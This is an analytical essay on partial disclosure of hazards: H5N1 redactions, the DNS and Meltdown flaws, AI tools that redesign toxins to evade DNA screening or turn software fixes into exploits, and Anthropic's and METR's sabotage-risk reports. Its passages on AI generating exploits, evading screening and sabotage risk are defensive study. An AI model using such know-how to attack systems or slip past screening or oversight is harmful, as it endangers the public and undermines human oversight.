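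Readers of the announcement learned that a panel of experts thought the missing details could be enough to repeat the work. The board's record strengthened this signal. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says that in 2005 the board reviewed papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus and recommended open publication. The board called its 2011 recommendation unprecedented.

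The board's members also explained their request publicly in January 2012, writing that the potential risk was "of unusually high magnitude" and comparing their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. Their chair, Paul Keim, told reporters that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The board had to justify such an unusual request, but its justification also drew attention to the papers.

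At first the board asked for the same kind of cuts in both papers, so the recommendation alone did not show which one worried it more, but the explanations partly did. The BBC's *Bird flu 'censorship' decision* reports that the acting chair had to explain why the board wanted to redact the Nature paper even though the virus it described was not highly pathogenic.

### Why nobody built the sharing system

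The journals agreed to consider leaving out data only if flu researchers and the people who monitor outbreaks could still get it. The US government promised to set up secure access for those with a legitimate need.

Export law made restricted sharing difficult. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), an NPR report, explains that basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only while researchers share it freely. When the two teams reluctantly agreed to limited distribution, they lost the exemption and could no longer freely show the details to colleagues abroad. Organisers needed export licences from the American and Dutch governments before foreign experts could read the revised manuscripts at the board's March 2012 meeting. The experts read paper copies and had to hand them back.

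Under a WHO framework adopted in 2011, countries that supply flu samples can expect to share in the benefits of research on them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, some of those countries might have seen a restricted list of readers as contrary to the framework and become less willing to send samples.

In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 participants to Geneva to discuss the papers. They asked which organisation would control access, what criteria it would use, and how so many scattered groups could keep the details confidential. Secrecy is harder to maintain as the number of groups grows. If each laboratory independently had a 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance that they stayed secret would be about 90% with ten laboratories but only about 13% with 200. The participants concluded that redaction was not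 viable for these two papers, given how urgently public health officials needed the information.

Accounts differ on whether officials had ruled out the American plan by March. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, told NPR that officials had said it "wouldn't be possible" to share the details with only some people. According to the board's November report, officials had not yet identified a mechanism for doing so but were still exploring the idea. On either account, the members could not rely on having such a mechanism when they voted.

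### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers did not seem to enable misuse in the near term. The data might help officials monitor the virus in nature. Members also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding information they needed for public health.

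NPR described the lack of a sharing system as one big reason for the change, because without one the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board's written findings do not describe it that way, although they call a secure sharing system a critical need for future cases. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the board did not say how much weight it gave each factor. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the board changed its position because it thought the details were safe, and how much because it thought withholding them was impractical.

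The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". To them, his virus appeared as dangerous as the natural strain, and Kawaoka's data concerned them less because he had worked with less virulent strains. By publishing this opinion, the board told readers which paper some of its experts thought more useful to an attacker. Rosengren had done something similar in his affidavit in the Progressive case, where he compared the secret bomb design with the alternatives. Leaving out the dissent would have avoided this, but the public would not have known how divided the board was.

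One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH about the review process in a letter that Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* dates to 12 April. According to the Congressional Research Service, he thought a flawed process had led to flawed decisions.

On 20 April the NIH's director announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the majority. Dutch export controls were still holding up Fouchier's paper. Fouchier told NPR that Science would have a constitutional right to publish his revision once he formally submitted it, and that the Dutch government wanted to prevent this. Both journals published their papers over the following months. Nature's editors, who had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, announced that they would not consider redacting key details of any future paper or limiting access to selected readers.

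### Were the methods the hazard?

Some participants at the Geneva meeting argued that redaction would achieve little, because knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing. Neither team had used novel methods. If these participants were right, an expert could already use the published result and the earlier literature to work out most of what the board wanted to hide.

But the participants had read both the full and the redacted versions, and some had been involved in the work. Like the defence experts who had seen Morland's article, they may have underestimated how hard the gaps were to fill. The WHO could have checked this by asking influenza experts who had seen only the redacted versions to fill them. Even experts who could guess the general method might have had to search for the particular mutations, and publishing the mutations would save them that work.

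The Congressional Research Service notes that published methods can let people repeat an experiment they lacked the skill or experience to devise. It adds that repeating the H5N1 experiments would still have required technical knowledge and skill beyond what the papers contained. Redacting the methods would therefore mainly have stopped people who were skilled enough to follow them but not to work them out themselves. The dispute was largely about how many such people there were, and nobody seems to have produced an estimate.

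The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority expected the mutation data to help with surveillance. The dissenters thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread, and that watching for these mutations might distract officials from more important ones. Kawaoka himself suggested looking for the traits that mutations give a virus rather than for specific mutations, an approach that would leave officials with less need for the mutation data.

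In its November report, the board set out four attributes to help people decide when to restrict H5N1 research:

- The work produces a virus that could do substantial harm to people or animals.
- The harm could happen in the near term.
- Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the work with little or no further information, and with readily available skills and equipment.

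The board had split on the last of these questions. The report acknowledges that people may disagree about how easily someone could misuse a piece of research, and that such assessments are informed but subjective.

The board's more practical advice was to look for such problems early in a research project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript. A funder that does this can agree on what to withhold, and how to share it, before results reach the press.

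### The al-Qaeda memo

The board's public warnings might have given someone the idea of using influenza as a weapon. The best-known evidence that warnings can do this comes from a computer that the Wall Street Journal obtained in Kabul after the fall of the Taliban. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military commander about chemical and biological weapons. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, he wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". He was referring to the enemy's frequent warnings that people could make such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get.

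The two men started a weapons programme the next month, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* reports that, according to al-Qaeda's files, the programme's head had made "significant progress" within months. Intelligence officials described him as a self-promoter, so that assessment may be too generous.

This is unusually direct evidence for an attention hazard, because Zawahiri was writing privately and helped decide what al-Qaeda would do. But he was also making a case for these weapons to a colleague, and the enemy's fear of them was a convenient argument. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition and notes that bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Both explanations may be right, since warnings could have drawn the leaders' attention to weapons they then wanted for their own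 reasons.

The memo also can't show how often warnings have this effect, because a group that heard the same warnings and ignored them would have had no reason to write about it. And Zawahiri was reacting to repeated public claims that the weapons were easy to make, not to a gap in a scientific paper. The memo is a good reason to avoid advertising how easy an attack would be, but weak evidence that a redaction would attract an attacker.

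### Managed access in 2025

Thirteen years after the flu dispute, Science published a paper whose authors had arranged managed access in advance. Microsoft researchers and colleagues studied the software that DNA-making companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern, such as toxins, so that this software often failed to recognise them.

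AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that researchers sent their redesigned sequences to four developers of screening software, whose systems missed hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. After the developers patched their software, each system missed only a few percent of them. The researchers used computer predictions to judge whether the proteins would work, so the study does not show how many would be harmful.

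In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, explains that the team copied the way security researchers handle newly discovered software flaws. It worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months, and delayed public disclosure until the patches were in wide use. It also consulted government agencies and outside experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint.

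The published paper describes the problem and the result. The team withheld the more hazardous data and code, including the redesigned toxin sequences, and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

Researchers can apply to IBBIS for the material by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert biosecurity committee reviews each request, and successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The scheme allows IBBIS to release material openly once the risk has fallen, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed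 tiered access for an information hazard.

Several of the obstacles of 2012 were smaller here. The study was computational, so it did not depend on virus samples from other countries. The developers who most urgently needed the sequences had received them before publication, whereas influenza surveillance involved laboratories worldwide. The authors and the journal could also set up the scheme without waiting for a government. Horvitz does not explain how the scheme deals with export controls, which could still matter if an applicant is abroad.

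Like the flu plan, the scheme withholds details of a finding that is already known. A Microsoft publication list includes a preprint on the project from December 2024, and the Science paper confirmed that the method of evading the software could work. Someone able to use similar design tools might not need the withheld sequences. The patches also help only where companies screen their orders. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) acknowledges that most screening is still voluntary and that standards vary between companies.

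There seems to be no public data on how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it has refused, how long decisions take, or whether anyone has used the material to reproduce the findings. The scheme shows that a journal will accept managed access and that an organisation can be set up to run it. It is still unknown whether the scheme gives honest researchers what they need while keeping others out.

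Carter and Butchello (2026) extend the idea from data to software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They sort tools into four levels of risk and match the checks on users to that level and the kind of access. They also ask developers to record what they learn from running managed access systems. IBBIS could do the same by publishing yearly figures on applications, refusals and waiting times, which would reveal nothing about the withheld sequences.

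## The Kaminsky and Meltdown flaws: partial disclosure of software vulnerabilities

The Microsoft team borrowed its plan from software security, where researchers routinely release a finding in parts. Someone who discovers a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the full details come out later. The weak point is the fix, because everyone who runs the software needs it and anyone who gets it can study it to find the flaw.

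### The Kaminsky flaw, July 2008

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a malicious site even if they had typed the right address. Software makers met at Microsoft on 31 March to discuss it, and a coordination centre then contacted roughly 150 vendors.

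On 8 July Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed, and Microsoft, Cisco and others released fixes the same day. He shared the details with only a small group of experts and, according to TechNewsWorld's *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs*, set a 30-day blackout on them. He also asked other researchers not to speculate in public. According to CGISecurity's *DNS Vulnerability Leaked By Matasano Security After Being Asked Not To* (2008), he made this request because online discussion could teach criminals to use the flaw before DNS server operators had fixed it.

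The details of Kaminsky's flaw stayed secret for 13 days. On 21 July Halvar Flake, an expert in taking software apart to see how it works, posted a guess at how it worked on his blog. A few hours later someone at Matasano Security, a firm that Kaminsky had briefed, posted a confirmation. The firm soon removed it and apologised, but other people had already copied it. In *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, a message to a security mailing list, natron (2008) called Flake's ideas "close, but incomplete" and thought Matasano had filled in the rest, "possibly by accident".

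*Details of DNS Flaw Leaked* (Zetter, 2008) reported on 22 July that Kaminsky's advice had changed to "Patch. Today. Now. Yes, stay late." A well-known maker of hacking tools expected a working exploit (a program that uses the flaw) by the end of that day.

Matasano's post confirmed Flake's guess, much as the government's affidavits had confirmed Morland's article. The confirmation probably saved attackers less time, though, because a guess about software is much easier to test than a bomb design.

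### What the public facts gave away

Whatever route Flake took, the announcement and the fixes had narrowed the search for everyone. Readers knew that the flaw was in DNS and that many vendors needed a fix on the same day. Separate teams seldom make the same programming mistake, so the fault was probably in the rules that all DNS programs follow.

The kind of fix also revealed that Kaminsky's secret had to involve forged replies. A DNS server accepts a reply only if it carries the right number, out of 65,536 possibilities. The fix made servers also vary a second number, with roughly 16,000 possibilities, so a single forged reply had about a one in a billion chance of matching both. Varying a second number helps only against someone who is guessing. Experts already knew that forgery was possible in principle, so they only had to work out what had made it so much more dangerous.

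The fix still didn't reveal which kind of forgery Kaminsky had found, because it made every kind harder. His talk on 6 August showed that the problem was much larger than the leak had suggested. eWeek's *DNS Flaw Underscores Danger of Taking Web Security for Granted* reports that he and others knew of 15 ways to run the attack.

### Meltdown, January 2018

Meltdown is a flaw in Intel processors that lets an ordinary program read memory belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux defence hid the kernel's memory from running programs. Linux developers do most of their work in public, so anyone could read the code for it. According to *Notes from the Intelpocalypse* (Corbet, 2018), rumours of a secret processor flaw began even before the Linux news site LWN first covered the defence in November 2017.

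The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) reported that the changes were public by 2 January, but with the explanatory comments in the code redacted. It also included a database test in which the new defence slowed the software by 17% at best and 23% at worst. Developers would hardly accept such a slowdown for a minor improvement, so readers could infer that the unexplained threat was serious.

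An engineer at AMD, Intel's main rival, gave another clue by publicly asking for AMD's processors to be left out of the defence. In a note quoted by a reader commenting on Schneier (2018), *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks*, the engineer wrote that AMD's processors were "not subject to the types of attacks" the defence prevented, and began to explain what their design did not allow. Anyone searching for the flaw could then look for something that Intel's processors allowed and AMD's didn't.

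Google published the details on 3 January, six days before the agreed date, according to Flashpoint, a security company. Google's announcement also covered a related group of flaws called Spectre, and Corbet wrote that the truth was worse than people had expected. The next day, in *Addressing Meltdown and Spectre in the kernel* (Corbet, 2018), he explained that Linux developers had not worked on the Spectre defences in public. Observers therefore had no unusual code changes from which to infer those flaws. The secrecy also left the main version of Linux with a defence against Meltdown but none against Spectre when the news broke.

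### Why a fix points to the flaw

In an invented example, a theatre updates its booking program by adding a single line, without explanation, that rejects any order for fewer than one ticket. A reader who compares the two versions can tell that the old one accepted an order for minus two tickets, and may guess that it paid the customer for them. If the theatre had rewritten the whole order form, the reader would have had many more possibilities to check.

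This is like Hansen's comparison of differently censored copies, except that the publisher can't prevent it by coordinating the censors. To work, the fix has to change the code at or near the flaw, so the two versions still differ there even if the publisher deletes the comments that explain the change.

Some software makers release security fixes without announcing them as such, which amounts to an unmarked redaction. Attackers then have to find the important change among many ordinary ones. AI makes this search easier. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its search for software flaws, describes using the company's own model, Claude, to look for such fixes, and an attacker could do the same.

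### From published fix to working exploit

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a Linux fix often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to reach the versions that people use, such as Ubuntu and Android. They tested whether an AI system could use a fix to trigger the flaw during that delay. For each of 100 Linux flaws, they gave the system only the fix and the unfixed kernel, with no internet access. The system succeeded if it wrote a program that crashed the unfixed kernel through the same flaw.

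*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test that Anthropic ran on its own model. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws, from which it chose 40 that looked usable. For each of the 40, it then had to write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Model | Flaws tried | Result required | Succeeded | Time | Cost |
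|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex (Pu and colleagues) | 100 | Crash | 47% | 34 minutes on average | $4.66 on average |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max (Pu and colleagues) | 100 | Crash | 56% | 19 minutes on average | $4.02 on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Carlini and colleagues) | 40 | Full control | More than half | Half a day for one case, under a day for another | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 for those two cases |

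The averages for the GPT models include failed attempts. When Pu and colleagues repeated the failed cases with the stronger model, its total rose to 64%.

A crash shows that the system has found the flaw, but an attacker usually wants control of the machine, and much of the work of getting it remains. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to do that remaining work. However, Pu and colleagues used only flaws that people had already exploited in a Google competition, so a typical flaw may be harder to exploit. The models don't seem to have succeeded by remembering old answers, because their success rate stayed above 50% for flaws reported after their training data ended.

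Anthropic's test is harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues picked the two cases with known costs because they best showed what the model could do, so those cases are weak evidence about the average. In a few other cases, the model referred to exploits that someone had already published. Both documented exploits require a setting that is turned off on most well-protected machines. Still, even 21 successes out of 40 would be a lot of working exploits to build from public information, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that each would once have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks to write.

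Failed attempts with GPT-5.1 Codex Max cost an average of $5.96. An attacker who spent that much on each of 200 changes in a new release would spend about $1,200 in total, so hiding a fix among ordinary changes gives less protection.

A written description of a flaw can help too. Entries in *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known flaws, are often brief. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), which tested three AI agents on flaws in web applications, the agents generally did better with such a description, though AutoGPT did not. Developers' safeguards, however, can hinder attackers. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports that models often refuse to write exploits, which lowers the number of real attempts. That protection depends on which models an attacker can get, and developers keep releasing new ones. For instance, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos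 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a successor to Mythos Preview in November.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and that it would give the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues had to describe these flaws when software makers had not yet fixed more than 99% of them. The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

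| Target | What Anthropic published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD | The product, the age of a flaw and a full explanation | Further flaws in the same products |
| Web browsers | That every major browser had flaws the model could exploit | The flaws and the exploits |
| A virtual machine monitor, which lets separate users share one computer | The kind of product, the kind of code containing the flaw, and what an attacker could do | The product's name and the details of the exploit |
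| Thousands of other flaws | A rough total and estimated severity | Nearly everything else |

The statement about browsers works like pooling, because it covers all the major ones and so doesn't help an attacker choose between them. The description of the virtual machine monitor is riskier, because Anthropic also revealed that it is written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. Few such products fit that description, so an attacker could have started with a short list of candidates and a good idea of which parts of the code to read.

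Carlini and colleagues recognised that readers couldn't check claims about unnamed flaws. For 15 of the withheld documents they published a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or find a different file with the same hash. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

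Until then, a hash proves very little, because the file behind it could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Fifteen documents are also a tiny sample of thousands of claimed flaws, and Anthropic chose them. A hash can also reveal the hidden text if that text is short. If Anthropic had hashed only a product's name, a reader could have hashed every likely name and looked for a match, much as Bland and colleagues tried names in a redacted gap. Hashing a long report makes this impractical.

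In May, Anthropic started a public ledger with a hash for each finding. At first, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, Anthropic adds the flaw's severity and status. It adds the product and the type of flaw when the time allowed for a fix has run out.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, began compiling his own list of flaws in April rather than wait for Anthropic's ledger. He used CVE entries, security advisories and the public record of changes to Linux. By November he had traced 442 flaws to Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's ledger listed only 217 fixed flaws. Garrity was using the mosaic effect to check a company's claims, and he had to rely on flaws that were already public.

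He thinks the claims were exaggerated. By his count, attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic service and confirmed six as minor, with nine still awaiting assessment. But careful disclosure may partly explain why attackers have used so few of the flaws that have become public. His count also misses any attacks that nobody has noticed.

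In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem, because readers had to take its word. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that hadn't been fixed, but that doesn't make its totals easier to believe, and the same announcement promoted the company's model.

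### When an early warning is worth the risk

Kaminsky could have let the vendors release their fixes quietly. Attackers might then have taken longer to notice the flaw, but many owners would have had no idea that the update was urgent. Suppose the owners fix a share p of the remaining vulnerable servers each day, and attackers have a working exploit after T days. From then on, the average number of days for which each server is exposed to attack is

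(1 − p)^T / p.

The rates in this table are invented, and only the 13 days comes from the Kaminsky case.

| | Share fixed each day (p) | Days until attackers have an exploit (T) | Average days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet fix | 2% | 30 | 27 |
| Fix with a public warning | 10% | 13 | 2.5 |
| Quiet fix, attackers use AI | 2% | 1 | 49 |
| Fix with a public warning, attackers use AI | 10% | 1 | 9 |

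The warning helps attackers start 17 days earlier but still reduces exposure by about 90%. In this example, it would be worthwhile even if it raised the daily repair rate only from 2% to just over 2.6%.

Nobody knows the real rates for 2008, and in particular how many owners would have acted without a warning. eWeek judged from Kaminsky's figures that a significant number of companies had protected themselves by August. eSecurity Planet's *The Black Hat Kaminsky DNS Flaw* reports that eight years later Paul Vixie, who wrote the original version of a leading DNS program, said some servers were still vulnerable but credited the publicity with speeding the arrival of a more secure version of DNS.

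AI changes which details are worth withholding. If attackers can turn a fix into an exploit in a day, hiding the explanation for a month after releasing the fix gains very little time and makes it harder for owners to judge whether the fix is urgent or has worked. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a released fix would give attackers "a complete blueprint". However, an explanation could still give attackers the information they lack about flaws that AI systems fail to reproduce.

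None of this is a reason to name a flaw before a fix exists. Until then, most owners can do nothing except switch the software off, so p is close to zero and any detail mainly helps attackers. Most of the Mythos Preview findings had no fix yet. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

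Flaws can't be kept secret indefinitely either, because other people find them. The Morning Paper's *Meltdown* (2018) notes that a Google researcher discovered Meltdown independently of the team that published the main paper on it. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates among Anthropic's findings by November, and Garrity had warned that the longer a finding is held, the more likely someone else is to get to it first. Anthropic follows the industry's usual practice of publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, but if it passes without a fix, attackers get the details while the software is still vulnerable.

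## Anthropic's and METR's risk reports: marked and unmarked redactions

A withheld software flaw usually becomes public once there is a fix, and outsiders can then check the researchers' claims about it. A passage a company cuts from a risk report may never become public, so readers need another reason to trust the cut. Since 2025, Anthropic and METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, have tried different ways to provide one.

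### The 2025 pilot

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published a report on "sabotage risk" from its Claude Opus 4 model, meaning the chance that harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is described in its text as practice for the reports that the company's safety policy would require for more capable models. Anthropic redacted some of the public version but let METR read all of it (Anthropic, 2025).

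METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
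- **Materiality:** whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redacted text concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how those models differ from one generation to the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Without that assurance, readers could not know whether the rest of the text was complete.

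Two redactions were material. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that the later Opus 4.1 was not dramatically different from Opus 4, but it withheld much of the evidence. METR agreed that the details should stay secret and asked for a summary. The final version therefore says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing and who has seen it, though not the estimate itself.

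*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on LessWrong, praised this arrangement but overstated METR's role by crediting it with verifying the claims that rested on secret evidence. METR wrote that it could not directly verify the compute estimates. It had also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions and wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had done only one interview when it published.

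After METR asked for details on a question about training, Anthropic looked into it again, found that its first answer might have been wrong, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the redacted and unredacted texts would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in what Anthropic believed.

### Five footnotes

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026, according to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. This time Anthropic marked five redactions with footnotes, each giving only the reason for the cut.

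| Subject of the surrounding passage | Reason given |
|---|---|
| The model's reliability on complex tasks | Intellectual property |
| Filters for training data | Intellectual property |
| Use of the model by other AI developers | Intellectual property |
| Differences between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Intellectual property |
| Security measures | Public safety |

These footnotes reveal less than black bars. Their wording is the same whether Anthropic cut a phrase or a page, so a reader can't measure the gap or test which words would fit. But each footnote still shows where text was removed, and the surrounding text usually reveals the subject. In the fourth row, for example, the missing text probably describes how Anthropic changed the model's training.

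The reasons given also let someone looking for dangerous material ignore four of the five redactions, much as the "public safety" label did in the arithmetic near the start. The fifth is in a list of security measures, which makes it more likely that the missing text would help an intruder, though a reader who saw only the label might suspect a hidden finding about weapons.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which applies the same four criteria, supports that reading. METR would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security reasons", which is more accurate and a little more revealing, though a careful reader could have guessed as much from the footnote's position.

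METR accepted the other four labels, but said that one of those passages, which it did not identify, was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The passage about other AI developers is the obvious candidate, since the other three are in technical discussions, but this is a guess. A competitor looking for methods to copy can learn from METR's remark that one of the four redactions doesn't hide any.

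METR also thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one of the five passages with little downside. Again it didn't say which passage, so readers don't know which one to ask for. This caution seems excessive, because if the information really is almost harmless, identifying the passage would have revealed very little.

METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR's approval of the redactions carries some weight because it disagreed with Anthropic elsewhere. It agreed that the overall risk was very low but found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning, and it was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims.

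However, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, so a harsher one might never have been published. Anthropic did let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

Outsiders can compare the number of marked redactions with METR's count. METR reported that five passages were missing from the public version, which has five redaction footnotes. If it had only four, readers would know that Anthropic had left one cut unmarked. They still have to trust METR that no other passages were removed.

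### What the footnotes don't cover

The footnotes mark only text that Anthropic deleted from a finished draft, so facts that it never included go unmarked. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not assess whether each of those answers belonged in the report.

METR's review made some of the answers public. Anthropic had used an AI model to check its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and reported that the check failed to run on a "small minority" of them, which METR gave as 4%. Anthropic also told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. A lower score meant a less capable model, which was slightly reassuring, but the error made METR a little more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

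The risk report repeats the system card's statement that none of 16 Anthropic employees surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. It also omits something the system card discloses elsewhere, that three of the 16 had at first called this likely, two had thought it already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Readers could have found this omission by comparing the two documents, which were both public, but nothing in the risk report would have prompted them to.

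Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read METR's review before publication, and METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its models' scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An appendix discloses the change and its subject, but the criticism itself is unmarked, so a reader who skips the appendix would not know it had been reworded.

Even after the rewording, readers can infer something about a redacted passage from the criticism. Anthropic argued that the two models were similar enough for experience with Opus 4.5 to be a useful guide to Opus 4.6. METR, which had seen secret details of the differences, thought they were too large for the older model's behaviour to be strongly reassuring. Readers therefore know that someone who has seen the evidence considers the differences more important than Anthropic does. A reviewer can hardly give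 an honest opinion on secret evidence without revealing something about it.

### Two versions and two reviews

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the risk report in response. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version, which METR received on 3 March. The review drops two significant criticisms and six minor ones, along with a point that Anthropic had already settled in private. It repeats the findings about redactions, so Anthropic had apparently not released the passage that METR thought Anthropic could partly publish.

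METR published both reviews and recommended the first, because it covers the report METR originally received. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version.

In the pilot, by contrast, METR published only its review of the final draft. A footnote disclosed that an earlier version of that review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, compared with 9 and 3 in the published one. Readers could tell that Anthropic had fixed many problems, but not which ones. Both reviews of the Opus 4.6 report are available, so readers can see which criticisms changed it. METR also lists every criticism it removed, so readers don't need to compare the two reviews themselves, as Hansen did with his censored documents.

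### One statement for four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their confidential facts METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report.

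The companies could redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR noted a removal in the text only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. A single "redaction summary statement" at the top covers everything else. METR wrote that, apart from the cases noted in the text, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

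METR admitted that it had left out a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and attached no reservations to that statement. Readers therefore see a weaker case than METR did. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a claim is as likely as not, and the published evidence makes it three times as likely as the alternative. The reader should put it at 75%. If METR has also seen five separate details that each raise the odds by a factor of 1.3, it should put the claim at about 92%, even though none of those details would seem highly relevant alone. A reader who finds METR more confident than the published evidence justifies can't tell whether it has seen such details or is overconfident.

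Anonymising a finding also protects less than it seems to when there are only four companies. If an assessor writes that one of them keeps a certain kind of record for 30 days, and two of the four have published different retention periods, only two candidates remain. The one without the 30-day policy can then identify the other, which knows that readers may soon identify it too. METR reduced this risk by trying not to encourage obvious comparisons between the companies, but this gave readers less information about which was safest.

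A company could also leave the project silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Suppose 100 companies join such a project and 20 of them have a serious problem. If half of those 20 leave and everyone else stays, the published report covers 90 companies, and 10 of them (11%) have a serious problem. A reader who doesn't know about the departures will underestimate how common such problems are.

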